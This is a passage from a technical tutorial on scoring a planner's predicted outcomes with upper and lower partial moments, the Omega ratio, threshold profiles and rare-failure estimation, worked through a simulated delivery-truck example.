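Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate. Suppose a model adds an error of size ε at every step, and the task multiplies any existing error by a factor L. After T steps, the error can reach

ε × (L^T − 1) / (L − 1)

With L = 1.05, the limit is about 350ε after 60 steps and 7,000ε after 120. If the task neither amplifies nor dampens errors (L = 1), it is 60ε and 120ε.

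Errors in predicted probabilities have a similar limit in tasks with discrete states, like the truck's. If the model puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next state at every step, its predicted capture rate can be wrong by up to 9.6 percentage points after ten steps and 39.5 after 50. These are worst cases, and errors in opposite directions often cancel.

In the 2023 study, Acharya and colleagues compared forecast and observed states over 120 steps of Pusher and 60 steps of the drone task. The probabilistic MLP's forecasts were furthest from the observations in both. The MLP assumes a bell curve, which suits Pusher badly because the arm may hit or miss the ball, splitting the possible futures into separate groups. A bell curve centred between the groups puts much of its probability where the ball never goes. The errors were larger for the drone than for Pusher, although the drone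 forecasts covered half as many steps.

Training on longer sequences can help. Conlon and colleagues trained their drone's network to predict ten steps ahead and penalized its errors at every step, although a mission lasted 60 steps. To limit the effect of the remaining errors, they used the network only to choose actions and used a physics simulator to produce the states in the rollouts.

### Runs that reach the step limit

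A truck that keeps dodging the gang could stay on the road for a long time, so the planner has to stop each rollout after a maximum number of steps. Suppose it stops the bold truck after six steps. The eight-step deliveries, which are 20% of all runs, then end on the road with a total of −600 instead of +200. This lowers the score from −0.07 to −0.26. Discarding the unfinished runs gives −0.13, which is also wrong because the slow runs differ from the rest.

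A step limit can also make a policy look better than it is. If the gang caught all those slow trucks at the eighth step, their returns would be −1800 and the correct score would be −0.43. The shortened sample would not change, so it would still score −0.26.

The planner should therefore record how many runs reached the limit. It can also calculate an upper bound on the true score by assuming that every unfinished truck delivers on its next step, which gives −0.04. There is no lower bound, because the step penalty keeps growing for as long as the truck stays on the road.

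It is better to set the limit high enough that hardly any runs reach it. For example, if a fifth of the remaining runs end at each step, fewer than one in a thousand are unfinished after 31 steps.

A time limit does no harm if it is also the user's deadline and the only outcome assessed is whether the task is finished by then. It can still distort other outcomes from the same runs. Conlon and colleagues stopped every drone flight at 60 seconds and recorded the time to the first target on a scale from 0 to 60. In strong wind, some simulated flights reached no target, so they had no arrival time. Recording 60 seconds for these flights would treat a failure as a late arrival.

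### Reusing earlier rollouts

Once the truck has set off, the original sample is out of date, but parts of it may still be useful. Suppose 800 of 10,000 rollouts passed through the truck's current state. Because the task is Markov, the rest of each of these rollouts is a valid sample of the truck's future if the policy and the model have not changed. The smaller sample makes the standard errors about 3.5 times as large.

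A drone never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so the planner has to accept rollouts that came close. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) also accepts close matches. *Approximate Bayesian Computation techniques (ABC)*, from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), describes it as a way to update probabilities by simulating many cases and keeping those that resemble the observations, without calculating how likely the observations are under each hypothesis.

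*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses ABC to help a machine work with an unfamiliar partner. The machine simulates the shared task under different assumptions about the partner's abilities, and keeps the assumptions whose simulated behaviour differs from the observed behaviour by less than a tolerance ε. A small ε leaves few assumptions, but a large one lets in some that don't fit.

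Jamison McGinley applied ABC to outcome assessment in a 2022 master's thesis at Colorado. According to Israelsen and colleagues, McGinley's method reuses the rollouts from earlier assessments and adds to them, so it needs less new simulation. If the old rollouts come from several plausible models, filtering them this way can also reduce ignorance, because models that predicted the journey so far more accurately contribute more of the rollouts that remain.

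Conlon and colleagues point out that nobody had yet applied McGinley's method directly to aircraft, and that a change during the mission can easily make old rollouts invalid. One safeguard is a check in their 2023 algorithm for ground robots. At each time step, it compares the state the robot observes with the stored predictions to decide whether to trigger a new assessment.

This check can miss changes further ahead. If the dispatcher learns by radio that a bridge has closed, everything the truck has observed so far may still match the predictions, but every rollout that crosses the bridge is wrong. Deleting those rollouts would leave only the journeys that would have avoided the bridge anyway, so the planner has to change the model, solve the task again and run a new batch.

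## Computing the score from upper and lower partial moments

Once the planner has a return distribution and a threshold, it can compute the score with arithmetic short enough to do by hand. It needs the upper and lower partial moments (UPM and LPM), whose general form raises every gain or shortfall to a power α, called the order:

UPM = average of max(Z − z*, 0)^α

LPM = average of max(z* − Z, 0)^α

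At order 1, these are the plain averages from the previous section.

For the bold policy at z* = 0, the UPM is 0.5 × 600 + 0.2 × 200 = 340 and the LPM is 0.3 × 1300 = 390. The ratio UPM/LPM is 0.87, so average losses slightly exceed average gains.

The ratio is awkward to read because it runs from 0 to infinity and balances at 1. Gains twice as large as losses give 2, but losses twice as large as gains give 0.5, which looks much closer to balance. Israelsen and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of the ratio and pass it through a logistic curve:

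I_O = 2 / (1 + e^(−k ln(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPM^k − LPM^k) / (UPM^k + LPM^k)

The two forms are equal because e^(−k ln x) equals x^(−k). The parameter k sets how steeply the score changes around balance. With k = 1, ratios of 2 and 0.5 become +0.33 and −0.33, and the bold policy scores (340 − 390) / (340 + 390) = −0.07. The ratio is then (1 + I_O) / (1 − I_O), so a score of +0.5 means that average gains are three times average losses, and +0.9 means 19 times.

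If no run misses the threshold, the LPM is zero and the ratio has no finite value, but the right-hand form still gives +1. That form is undefined only if every return equals z*, which makes both moments zero. Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2023), in *Comparative risk aversion vs. threshold choice in the Omega ratio*, set the ratio to 1 in that case, which gives a score of 0. That score doesn't suit a truck that always does what the user asked. Generalized outcome assessment avoids the problem by counting a result at the threshold as a small gain.

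### Where the ratio came from

Investors had for decades used the lower partial moment alone to measure downside risk, or how badly a portfolio might miss a target. In *Portfolio optimization in an upside potential and downside risk framework*, Cumova and Nawrocki (2014) say the measure's main disadvantage is that the preferences behind it are linear above the target, so each extra point of profit is worth the same as the last, however the investor feels about large gains. They credit Holthausen (1981) and Kang and colleagues (1996) with adding an upper partial moment to address this.

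Caporin, Costola and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Ab)Use of Omega?*, trace the order-1 ratio to the gain-loss ratio that Bernardo and Ledoit proposed in 2000, which used a threshold of zero. Keating and Shadwick (2002), in *A Universal Performance Measure*, let the investor choose the threshold and named the result Omega. They started from a simple bet, which a gambler judges by comparing the possible win with the possible loss, each multiplied by its probability. An investment has many possible wins and losses, so the investor adds up the weighted wins and the weighted losses separately, but first has to decide what counts as a loss. For a pensioner that might be any return below inflation, and for a growth fund any return below a stock index.

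Keating and Shadwick were criticizing the Sharpe ratio, the standard measure of portfolio performance, which divides the mean return above a benchmark by the standard deviation. The standard deviation treats a surprising gain as just as risky as a surprising loss. They also pointed out that two portfolios can have the same mean and standard deviation but very different chances of disaster.

Israelsen and colleagues arrived at the same ratio from psychology. They first considered cumulative prospect theory. Besides the reference point and the heavier weight on losses, the theory holds that people overweight the probability of extreme results. As a formula,

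M = ∫ v(z) d[w(F(z))] over losses + ∫ v(z) d[−w(1 − F(z))] over gains

where F(z) is the probability of a result no higher than z, the function v converts a gain or loss into its felt value, and w distorts the probabilities. To use it, a designer would have to find v and w for each user, which is difficult. Israelsen and colleagues turned to partial moments as a simpler family that, in its general form, includes prospect theory's utilities as special cases.

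The version they adopted keeps only the reference point from prospect theory. At order 1, a point lost counts as much as a point gained, and probabilities are not distorted. Prospect theory is a good argument for using a threshold, but it does not support the equal weights. A designer who wanted to restore the heavier weight on losses could multiply the LPM by a constant. If each point lost counts double, the bold policy's score drops from −0.07 to −0.39.

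### Which ratio is Omega

Israelsen and colleagues give the name "Omega ratio" to order 0, where the UPM is the probability of an acceptable return and the LPM is the probability of an unacceptable one. They cite Kapsos, Zymler and colleagues, in *Optimizing the Omega ratio using linear programming*, for the name. But Keating and Shadwick, who introduced it, defined Omega as a ratio of two areas:

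Ω(r) = ∫ from r to b of [1 − F(x)] dx ÷ ∫ from a to r of F(x) dx

Here r is the threshold, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible returns. For the bold policy with r = 0, the chance of a return above x is 0.7 when x is between 0 and 200, and 0.5 when x is between 200 and 600. The upper area is therefore 0.7 × 200 + 0.5 × 400 = 340. F(x) is 0.3 when x is between −1300 and 0, so the lower area is 0.3 × 1300 = 390.

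The upper and lower areas are the order-1 partial moments. For example, a return of 600 exceeds every x between 0 and 600, so it adds its probability times its margin of 600 to the upper area. Caporin and colleagues and Balter and colleagues both define Omega as the ratio at order 1. The ratio at order 0 is the odds of success.

Keating and Shadwick may have contributed to the confusion, since they open with examples that use the odds before they define Omega. For two assets with normally distributed returns and a threshold of 8, they give odds of 0.254 and 0.338. Calculated from their definition, the Omegas of the same assets are about 0.12 and 0.18. Israelsen and colleagues (2018) described the UPM/LPM score as measuring how much probability lies on each side of the threshold, which also fits order 0. The formula that McGinley and Ahmed credit to Aitken's thesis is order 1.

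The label matters when comparing papers. Israelsen and colleagues say that the work by Acharya and colleagues on learned world models used the "Omega ratio" version of the score, by which they mean the odds. A reader who used the finance literature's definition of Omega for the bold policy would get −0.07 instead of the intended +0.40.

### Choosing the order and the steepness

The order changes the bold policy's score a great deal, even though the truck, the gang and the threshold stay the same.

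| Order α | UPM | LPM | UPM/LPM | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 340 | 390 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 188,000 | 507,000 | 0.37 | −0.46 |

At order 0, the score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of an acceptable return. That is all a user needs when only success or failure matters, but Israelsen and colleagues consider it too coarse for other tasks. They chose order 1 because a user can understand an average gain and an average shortfall without training. They accept that higher orders may help designers, but expect other users to find them hard to interpret.

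Order 1 ignores how losses vary around their average. Suppose that half of the captures produced a shortfall of 800 and the other half 1800, instead of 1300 every time. The average shortfall is the same, so the LPM is still 390 and the score is still −0.07, although the worst case is much worse. At order 2 the LPM rises from 507,000 to 582,000, and the score falls from −0.46 to −0.51. *Computational Asset Allocation* (2006) describes a higher order as a stronger inclination towards extreme events when it applies to gains, and a stronger dislike of them when it applies to losses. As the order increases, the score depends more on the result furthest from the threshold. For the bold policy that result is a capture, and order 3 gives −0.71.

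Part of the drop from order 1 to order 2 occurs because squaring stretches the ratio, not because of attitudes to extremes. A bet that wins 20 or loses 10 with equal probability has a ratio of 2 at order 1 and 4 at order 2, so its score rises from +0.33 to +0.60. Setting k = ½ at order 2 takes the square root of each moment, which returns the bet's score to +0.33. The same correction changes the bold policy's score from −0.46 to −0.24. A designer who wants to compare orders should therefore set k = 1/α, or some of the difference will come from this stretching.

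The ratio can also use different orders above and below the threshold, as the Farinelli-Tibiletti ratio does in finance. A cautious dispatcher might want order 1 for gains and order 2 for losses. Israelsen and colleagues avoid mixed orders because the result could have mixed units, such as points divided by squared points. Taking the square root of the LPM fixes the units and gives the bold policy a score of −0.35. The simpler reason to avoid mixed orders is that this score would be hard to explain to a dispatcher.

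The steepness k matters less. It cannot change the sign of a score or the ranking of two policies, because a larger ratio always gives a larger score. It only changes how far the scores are from zero. For the bold policy at order 1, the score is −0.03 with k = ½, −0.14 with k = 2 and −0.33 with k = 5. Someone could make a marginal truck look clearly bad by raising k, so the evaluator should fix k in advance, along with the threshold. Keeping k = 1 also gives the score a simple meaning.

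### The score as a mean margin

In any single run, either the gain or the shortfall is zero. The gain minus the shortfall is therefore always Z − z*, and the gain plus the shortfall is always the distance between Z and z*. Averaging over all runs gives

UPM − LPM = μ − z*

UPM + LPM = average of |Z − z*|

where μ is the mean return. At order 1 with k = 1, the score is the first line divided by the second:

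I_O = (μ − z*) / average of |Z − z*|

The score is the mean margin over the threshold divided by the average distance from it. For the bold policy at z* = 0, it is −50/730 = −0.07. At z* = 300, the mean margin is −350 and the average distance is 650, so the score is −0.54. Balter and colleagues give the matching result for Omega, which equals 1 plus the ratio of the mean margin to the LPM.

The denominator is always positive, so the score is positive when the mean return is above z* and negative when it is below. Spread affects only how far the score is from zero. The sign does not show whether most runs succeed, since the bold policy delivers in 70% of runs but has a negative score. Israelsen and colleagues rejected the value function largely because it is only an average, yet the sign of their own score depends on that same average, apart from the discount.

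They also argue that partial moments account for the full shape of the distribution. This claim is too strong for a single threshold, because two return distributions with the same mean and the same average distance from z* get the same score even if they differ in other ways.

Balter and colleagues describe a transformation of the return distribution that turns Omega into ordinary odds of success, in effect by weighting every run by its distance from the threshold. Order 1 can therefore also be read as a success rate in which a run that misses by 1000 has ten times the weight of a run that misses by 100. Deliveries supply 340 of the bold policy's total distance of 730, or 46.6%, and putting that share into the order-0 formula gives 2 × 0.466 − 1 = −0.07.

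### Why a narrow margin still scores +1

If every return is above z*, the mean margin and the average distance are equal, and the score is +1. At z* = 0, a truck that always delivers in nine steps, for a return of 100, scores +1, and so does one that always delivers in a single step, for a return of 900. Israelsen and colleagues describe a score of +1 as certainty that the system will "vastly overperform", but it shows only that no predicted run falls short.

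This would matter less if predictions were exact. Suppose the nine-step truck meets roadworks that the world model left out, and every run takes two steps longer. All its returns drop from 100 to −100, and its score jumps from +1 to −1. With the same delay, the one-step truck would still score +1. A user can see this difference only by checking the UPM, which is 100 for the nine-step truck and 900 for the one-step truck, or by computing the score at a stricter threshold. A batch of rollouts can also score +1 because it missed a rare failure.

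The tie at +1 also causes a problem when comparing policies. Balter and colleagues point out that someone who ranked prospects by Omega would refuse to exchange a certain result above the threshold for any gamble with unbounded losses, however favourable its average. They conclude that the ratio compares certain results poorly and exclude them from their analysis. Excluding them is harder for a planner, because a good policy on an easy road network may well meet the threshold in every simulated run.

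### When a wider spread raises the score

Widening the spread of returns without changing their mean does not affect the numerator of the score and can only increase the denominator, so the score moves towards zero. This lowers the score when the mean is above z* and the score is positive, as a cautious user would want, but raises it when the mean is below z* and the score is negative.

The two assets in Keating and Shadwick's opening example show both effects. Each has a mean return of 7, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5. For an investor whose threshold is 6, the narrower asset scores +0.79 and the wider one +0.69. For an investor whose threshold is 8, the scores are −0.79 and −0.69, so the wider asset scores higher. Keating and Shadwick defend this reversal on the grounds that an asset averaging 7 will fall short of 8 unless its return is unusually high, which is more likely with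 the wider asset.

The defence works when the extra spread makes success more likely, but the score also rises when success is no more likely. Suppose one truck returns +100 or −200 with equal probability, and another returns +1000 or −1100. Both average −50 and succeed half the time. With z* = 0, the first scores −0.33 and the second −0.05, even though the second truck's losses are more than five times as large. Caporin and colleagues object to Omega for this reason. Large gains can offset large losses in the ratio, so two investments with almost the same mean can get almost the same Omega even when one is obviously riskier.

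Their formal test is second-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if every risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility would like it at least as much. The cautious policy, which returns 0 or −100 with equal probability, dominates the bold policy, since both have a mean of −50 and the bold one is far more spread out. Yet at z* = 0 the cautious policy scores −1 and the bold one −0.07. Caporin and colleagues conclude that analysts should use Omega only with caution.

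Balter and colleagues, summarizing later work, report that the conflict disappears if users compare only prospects whose mean is at or above the threshold. This restricts comparisons to Omega values above 1, or to positive outcome scores. Positive scores never rank a policy above one that all risk-averse people would prefer to it, but negative scores can. Investors usually set the threshold below the mean, so they seldom have this problem. A dispatcher with a hard road network will have it often, because even the best policy there may average less than z*. It would be reasonable to treat any negative score as a warning and not to use two negative scores to choose the better truck.

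Caporin and colleagues also found that Omega and the Sharpe ratio ranked both ordinary and hedge funds very similarly on real market data. The mean-margin formula helps to explain why. The Sharpe ratio divides the mean margin by the standard deviation, while the score divides it by the average distance from the threshold. For bell curves, the two always give the same ranking if the Sharpe ratio uses z* as its benchmark. The truck's returns form two separate humps, so the rankings may not agree there, even though the formulas are similar.

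### Scores over many thresholds

Each score applies to one threshold. The planner can reuse the same rollouts to compute the score at many thresholds, which gives a profile of the policy.

| Threshold z* | Least that is acceptable | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1300 | Capture after 3 steps | +1 | +1 |
| −500 | Delivery within 15 steps | +0.48 | +1 |
| −150 | Delivery within 11 steps | +0.13 | +1 |
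| −50 | Delivery within 10 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Delivery within 10 steps | −0.07 | −1 |
| 300 | Delivery within 7 steps | −0.54 | −1 |
| 600 | Delivery within 4 steps | −1 | −1 |

The profile never rises as the threshold increases, and it crosses zero at the mean return, which is −50 for both policies. In *An Introduction to Omega* (2002), Keating and Shadwick note that a steeper curve means less chance of extreme results. The cautious policy's profile falls from +1 to −1 within 100 points of return, while the bold policy's profile takes 1,900 points to do the same.

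The preferred policy changes where two profiles cross. The scores favor the cautious truck for a dispatcher who accepts −150 and the bold truck for one who insists on 0. The stricter dispatcher gets the truck that loses its cargo in 30% of runs because raising the threshold turns more of the safe, slow deliveries into failures, until only a risky delivery can succeed.

For this reason, practitioners in finance often read a higher threshold as a greater appetite for risk. Balter and colleagues tested this reading for thresholds below the mean by asking how much extra return someone who ranks by Omega would demand before taking on a small additional gamble. The demand shrinks as the threshold rises if two conditions hold. The additional gamble must be no larger after good returns than after bad ones, and the density of returns below the threshold must be log-concave, which roughly means that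 it has a single hump and a tail that falls off at least exponentially. The reading may fail if the tail is heavy or if the density has two humps below the threshold, as it could for a truck that can fail in two distinct ways, such as capture and breakdown.

The whole profile holds far more information than any one score. Keating and Shadwick show that Omega over all thresholds is equivalent to the return distribution, and the same is true of the scores. For example, the bold policy's capture rate can be worked out from its profile alone. The profile crosses zero at the mean, which is −50. The unrounded scores at −1000 and −500 are 0.841 and 0.484, and dividing the mean margins of 950 and 450 by them gives average distances of about 1,130 and 930. If a share q of runs lies below both thresholds and none lies between them, raising the threshold by 500 moves it 500 further from those runs and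 500 closer to the rest, so the average distance changes by 500 × (2q − 1). It fell by 200, so q is 0.3.

Omega is free of sampling uncertainty only as a description of the returns already observed. Keating and Shadwick claim that it has no such uncertainty at all, because analysts compute it directly from those returns. But a planner uses the score to assess a future run, and for the bold policy a batch of 100 rollouts leaves a margin of ±0.22 around the score at z* = 0.

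The profile also shows that the score can depend heavily on how a deadline is converted into a return. The truck's returns come in multiples of 100, so every threshold above −100 and up to 0 represents the same requirement, delivery within ten steps without capture. Yet the cautious policy's score falls from almost +1 to −1 over that range. At z* = −99, its ten-step deliveries exceed the threshold by 99 and its eleven-step deliveries fall short by 1, for a score of +0.98. At z* = 0, the ten-step deliveries gain nothing and the eleven-step deliveries fall short by 100, for a score of −1. Two engineers could therefore convert the same deadline in good faith and give the dispatcher opposite answers. The order-0 score is 0 throughout the range, because half of the runs meet the deadline at every threshold in it. If the score changes sharply between neighbouring thresholds, the user should also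 check the success rate.

McGinley and Ahmed designed a prototype display along these lines for a simulated lunar rover. It marks several thresholds on the predicted return distribution, so that the operator can see how the reported confidence depends on the threshold chosen. Balter and colleagues suggest two ways an investor can reach a decision from a profile. The investor can choose one threshold for outside reasons, such as the return on a safe asset, or use the profile to pick a few promising options and study those with other tools. For the truck, the customer's deadline could set the threshold.

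### Does a better policy always score higher?

The formula can now be tested against the ranking condition that Israelsen and colleagues set for a meta-utility. Ignoring the discount, the condition requires that a policy with a higher mean return get a higher score, and vice versa.

The bold and cautious policies have equal means but different scores, and the score can even rank a policy with a higher mean below one with a lower mean. Let z* = 0. A policy that always returns 1 has a mean of 1 and scores +1. Another policy returns +100 with a probability of 55% and −100 with a probability of 45%. Its mean is 55 − 45 = 10 and its average distance from the threshold is 100, so it scores 10/100 = 0.1. Changing the order of the partial moments does not fix this, because the first policy always beats the threshold and so scores +1 at any order, while the gamble scores 0.1 at any order because its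 gains and losses are the same size. Changing k does not fix it either, since k never changes a ranking.

The same conflict can arise between two plausible trucks. Suppose a fast truck delivers in four steps in 85% of runs, and the gang catches it after three steps in the rest. Its mean return is 0.85 × 600 − 0.15 × 1300 = 315, and its score at z* = 0 is 315/705 = +0.45. A steady truck delivers in nine steps half the time and in ten steps otherwise. Its mean return is only 50, but its score is +1. A solver that maximizes mean return would choose the fast truck, but a dispatcher who needs the doughnuts within ten steps would be right to send the steady one. In this case the score is the better guide, and the requirement is too strict.

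The two rankings agree in some common situations. If one policy's mean is above the threshold and the other's is below, only the one with the higher mean has a positive score. The rankings also never conflict when one policy is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given return, because its UPM cannot then be lower, nor its LPM higher. Many software faults make a policy worse in this way, such as a bug that adds a wasted step to every run. Such a fault cannot raise the score, although the score may stay at +1 or −1.

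Deliberately worsening a policy is therefore a fair test as long as every result gets worse. But a solver that switches from the fast route to the steady one loses 265 points of value while its score rises by 0.55, so a rising score does not show that the solver has improved by the measure it optimizes.

### The synthetic cases and the truck simulations

Israelsen and colleagues checked the formula on twelve made-up distributions, each with only one or two possible returns, using z* = 0 throughout. Two had only positive returns, and both scored +1 regardless of how large the returns were. The same two distributions with the signs of the returns reversed scored −1. Two others had equal chances of a gain and a loss of the same size, and both scored 0.

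The most informative case gives equal probability to a gain of 25 and a loss of 5. The odds of success are even, so the order 0 score is 0. The average gain is five times the average loss, so the order 1 score is about +0.67. This is the only case discussed in which the two orders clearly disagree, and it is a fair argument for order 1 if the user cares about margins.

The remaining cases came in pairs with the same score and the same probabilities, but one distribution in each pair had its gain and loss closer together. To illustrate, an even chance of +2 or −1 and an even chance of +20 or −10 both score +0.33. Israelsen and colleagues also warn that a moderately positive score could come from frequent small gains with a rare large loss, or from a rare large gain with frequent small losses.

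They suggest resolving such ties with a higher order or with separate thresholds for gains and losses, and add that the threshold profile can give further insight. A higher order cannot separate a bet of +2 or −1 from a bet of +20 or −10, because the gain is twice the loss in both, and order 2 gives +0.60 each time. Separate thresholds and the threshold profile can distinguish them. Moving the threshold to 1 gives −0.33 for the small bet and +0.27 for the large one. A higher order helps when the tied distributions trade probability against size. An even chance of +3 or −1 ties at +0.50 with a 75% chance of +1 and a 25% chance of −1, and order 2 separates them into +0.80 and +0.50.

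The doughnut truck's score at z* = 0 was negative over 10,000 simulated runs, in which captures slightly outnumbered deliveries. Because no better policy exists, Israelsen and colleagues conclude that the roads and starting positions make the task hard. By the mean-margin formula, a negative score also means the average return was below zero.

With these rewards, a truck needs much more than an even record to score above zero. If it delivers with probability p and a run lasts n steps on average, its mean return is 1000 × (2p − 1) − 100n. The mean is positive only if

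p > 0.5 + n/20

A truck whose runs last five steps on average must deliver more than 75% of the time to score above zero. The bold policy's runs average 4.5 steps, so it would need to deliver more than 72.5% of the time, and it falls just short at 70%. A dispatcher who took a score of zero to mean an even chance of delivery would misjudge both trucks.

The scores, each based on 1,000 simulations, rose across the three progressively easier road networks, as they should. This is a weak test, because the networks differ so much that the share of successful deliveries would almost certainly have ranked them the same way. A harder test would use networks that the success rate and the average margin rank differently, and check which ranking dispatchers would endorse.

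## Handling rare failures

A planner can apply the formula correctly and still report a badly wrong score if its rollouts miss a rare failure, a bad outcome so improbable that a normal batch may not contain it. Suppose a policy returns +10 with a probability of 0.999 and −10,000 with a probability of 0.001, and z* = 0. The UPM is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 and the LPM is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The score is −0.0005, or practically 0, because the expected loss from the rare failure about equals the expected gain from all the other runs.

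The planner has to estimate this from rollouts. In a batch of 100, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that every run returns +10. If they all do, the estimated LPM is zero and the score is +1. If exactly one run fails, the estimated LPM is 100 and the score is −0.82.

| Failures in the batch | Chance with 100 rollouts | Score | Chance with 1,000 rollouts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | +1 | 36.8% | +1 |
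| 1 | 9.1% | −0.82 | 36.8% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.4% | −0.91 | 18.4% | −0.33 |
| 3 or more | under 0.1% | −0.94 or lower | 8.0% | −0.50 or lower |

A batch of 100 rollouts cannot give a score near the true one, because its failure rate is either zero or at least ten times too high. With 10,000 rollouts, the most that Israelsen and colleagues used for the truck, this policy would usually score between −0.26 and +0.43. Estimating its score to within ±0.05 takes nearly 400,000 rollouts. Changing the order of the partial moments does not help, because a batch with no failures scores +1 at every order.

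### What a clean batch proves

If the failure probability is q, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

q_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a failure, the bound is 2.95%. The approximation 3/n is called the rule of three. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) report in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that researchers in emergency medicine recommend the rule for events that are rare or have not yet occurred.

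Multiplying the bound on the failure probability by the worst possible loss gives a bound on the LPM. The LPM could be as high as 0.0295 × 10,000 = 295, while the UPM would be 0.9705 × 10 = 9.7, for a score of −0.94. A planner with 100 clean runs should therefore report a score range of about −0.94 to +1. A batch with one failure is almost as uninformative, since its score of −0.82 is compatible with anything from −0.96 to +0.32.

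The score is above 0 only if q is below 10/10,010, or just under 0.1%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Showing that the score is above +0.5 takes about 9,000. The number of runs needed to show a positive score is roughly three times the ratio of the worst loss to the ordinary gain. In this example the true score is very slightly negative, so the policy should fail the test, and it will 95% of the time, because at least one of the 3,000 runs will end in failure.

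Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by comparing how probable it is under two failure rates. The paper is about safety tests of AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to a planner's rollouts. A run of 100 clean rollouts is 0.95 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely favours the lower rate. One failure in the 100 is 1.9 times as probable at the higher rate. On the logarithmic scale Kaur uses, that single failure provides about 13 times as much evidence as the clean batch. The order reverses when failures are common. For deciding between rates of 2% and 1%, 100 clean runs would be stronger evidence than one failure, because a clean batch would be unlikely at 2%.

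This all depends on the assumed worst loss. If the policy could lose 100,000 instead of 10,000, a positive score would take about 30,000 clean runs. In the doughnut truck's task, the designer can calculate the worst loss from the penalties and the maximum number of steps, but other tasks have no such limit. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited harm.

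### Testing until the result looks good

The rule of three assumes that the number of rollouts was fixed in advance. Suppose a user runs 3,000 rollouts, sees a failure, dismisses it as bad luck and runs another 3,000, continuing until a batch has no failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, each batch has a 5% chance of having no failures, so the user is more likely than not to get such a batch within 14 tries.

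Li and colleagues give a bound that stays valid however often the tester looks at it. It covers the probability that the next run will contain a kind of failure that has not appeared before. Their proof imagines a gambler who bets that this probability is below some value u. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(u − x)

where x is 1 if the run showed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. As long as the true probability is u or more, the game is not in the gambler's favour, and the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 5%. If the money does reach 20, the tester can conclude that the probability is below u. With λ = 1 and u = 0.001, this takes about 3,000 clean runs, the same as before. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times, so that a burst of new failures early in testing does not ruin the gambler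 for good.

They tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the bound stayed above the true probability throughout the trial, against a target of 95%. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that fewer than one session in ten would produce a new kind of failure. The rule of three would need only 29 clean runs for the same figure, but these agents kept failing in new ways, and the gambler lost money each time.

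To account for unseen kinds of failure in the outcome score, the planner would compute the lower partial moment (LPM) from the failures it has seen, then add the worst loss multiplied by the bound on the probability of a new kind of failure.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the simulator produce failures more often and gives each one less weight to compensate. For the same policy, the planner might draw failures 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. Each then counts as 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 of a failure. A batch of 100 rollouts contains about ten failures, which together count as 0.1 of a failure, and 0.1/100 is the true rate of 0.001. The chance of a batch without any failures drops from 90% to about 1 in 38,000. Estimating the score to within ±0.05 takes about 3,500 rollouts instead of nearly 400,000.

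The planner can calculate the weight from the probabilities of the individual steps, so it doesn't need the failure's overall probability of 0.001 beforehand. Suppose the failure happens when the motorcycle gang makes three particular moves in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The planner raises each probability to 46.4%, so the failure happens in 0.464³ = 10% of rollouts. The weight is the product of the three ratios, (0.1/0.464)³ = 0.01.

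Choosing which steps to make more likely is the difficult part. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a neural network to choose the altered probabilities from the current state. They compared it with ordinary rollouts and with the cross-entropy method, whose altered probabilities did not depend on the state in this comparison. Each method had 50,000 rollouts per trial. The table gives the average error in the estimated failure probability, as a percentage of the true value.

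| Simulated system | Failures per 100,000 runs | Ordinary rollouts | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" values came from 10 million ordinary rollouts, which would have contained only about 200 pendulum failures. The "true" pendulum value is therefore uncertain by several percent, and the state-dependent method may be even more accurate there than the 6% suggests.

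The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction, so it missed about half of the failure probability. Its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied by only about five percentage points between trials, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the error.

A related problem arises when the altered simulator can produce a kind of failure but does so too rarely. Suppose half of the 0.001 failure probability comes from captures and half from a weak bridge. The planner draws captures at 10% but mistakenly makes bridge failures rarer, at 1 in 100,000. About 99% of batches of 1,000 contain no bridge failure, and their score comes out near +0.33 instead of 0. In the remaining 1%, a single bridge failure has a weight of 50 and pushes the score to about −0.96. The estimated failure probability is correct on average but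 wrong in almost every batch. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even though the altered simulator produces more failures overall.

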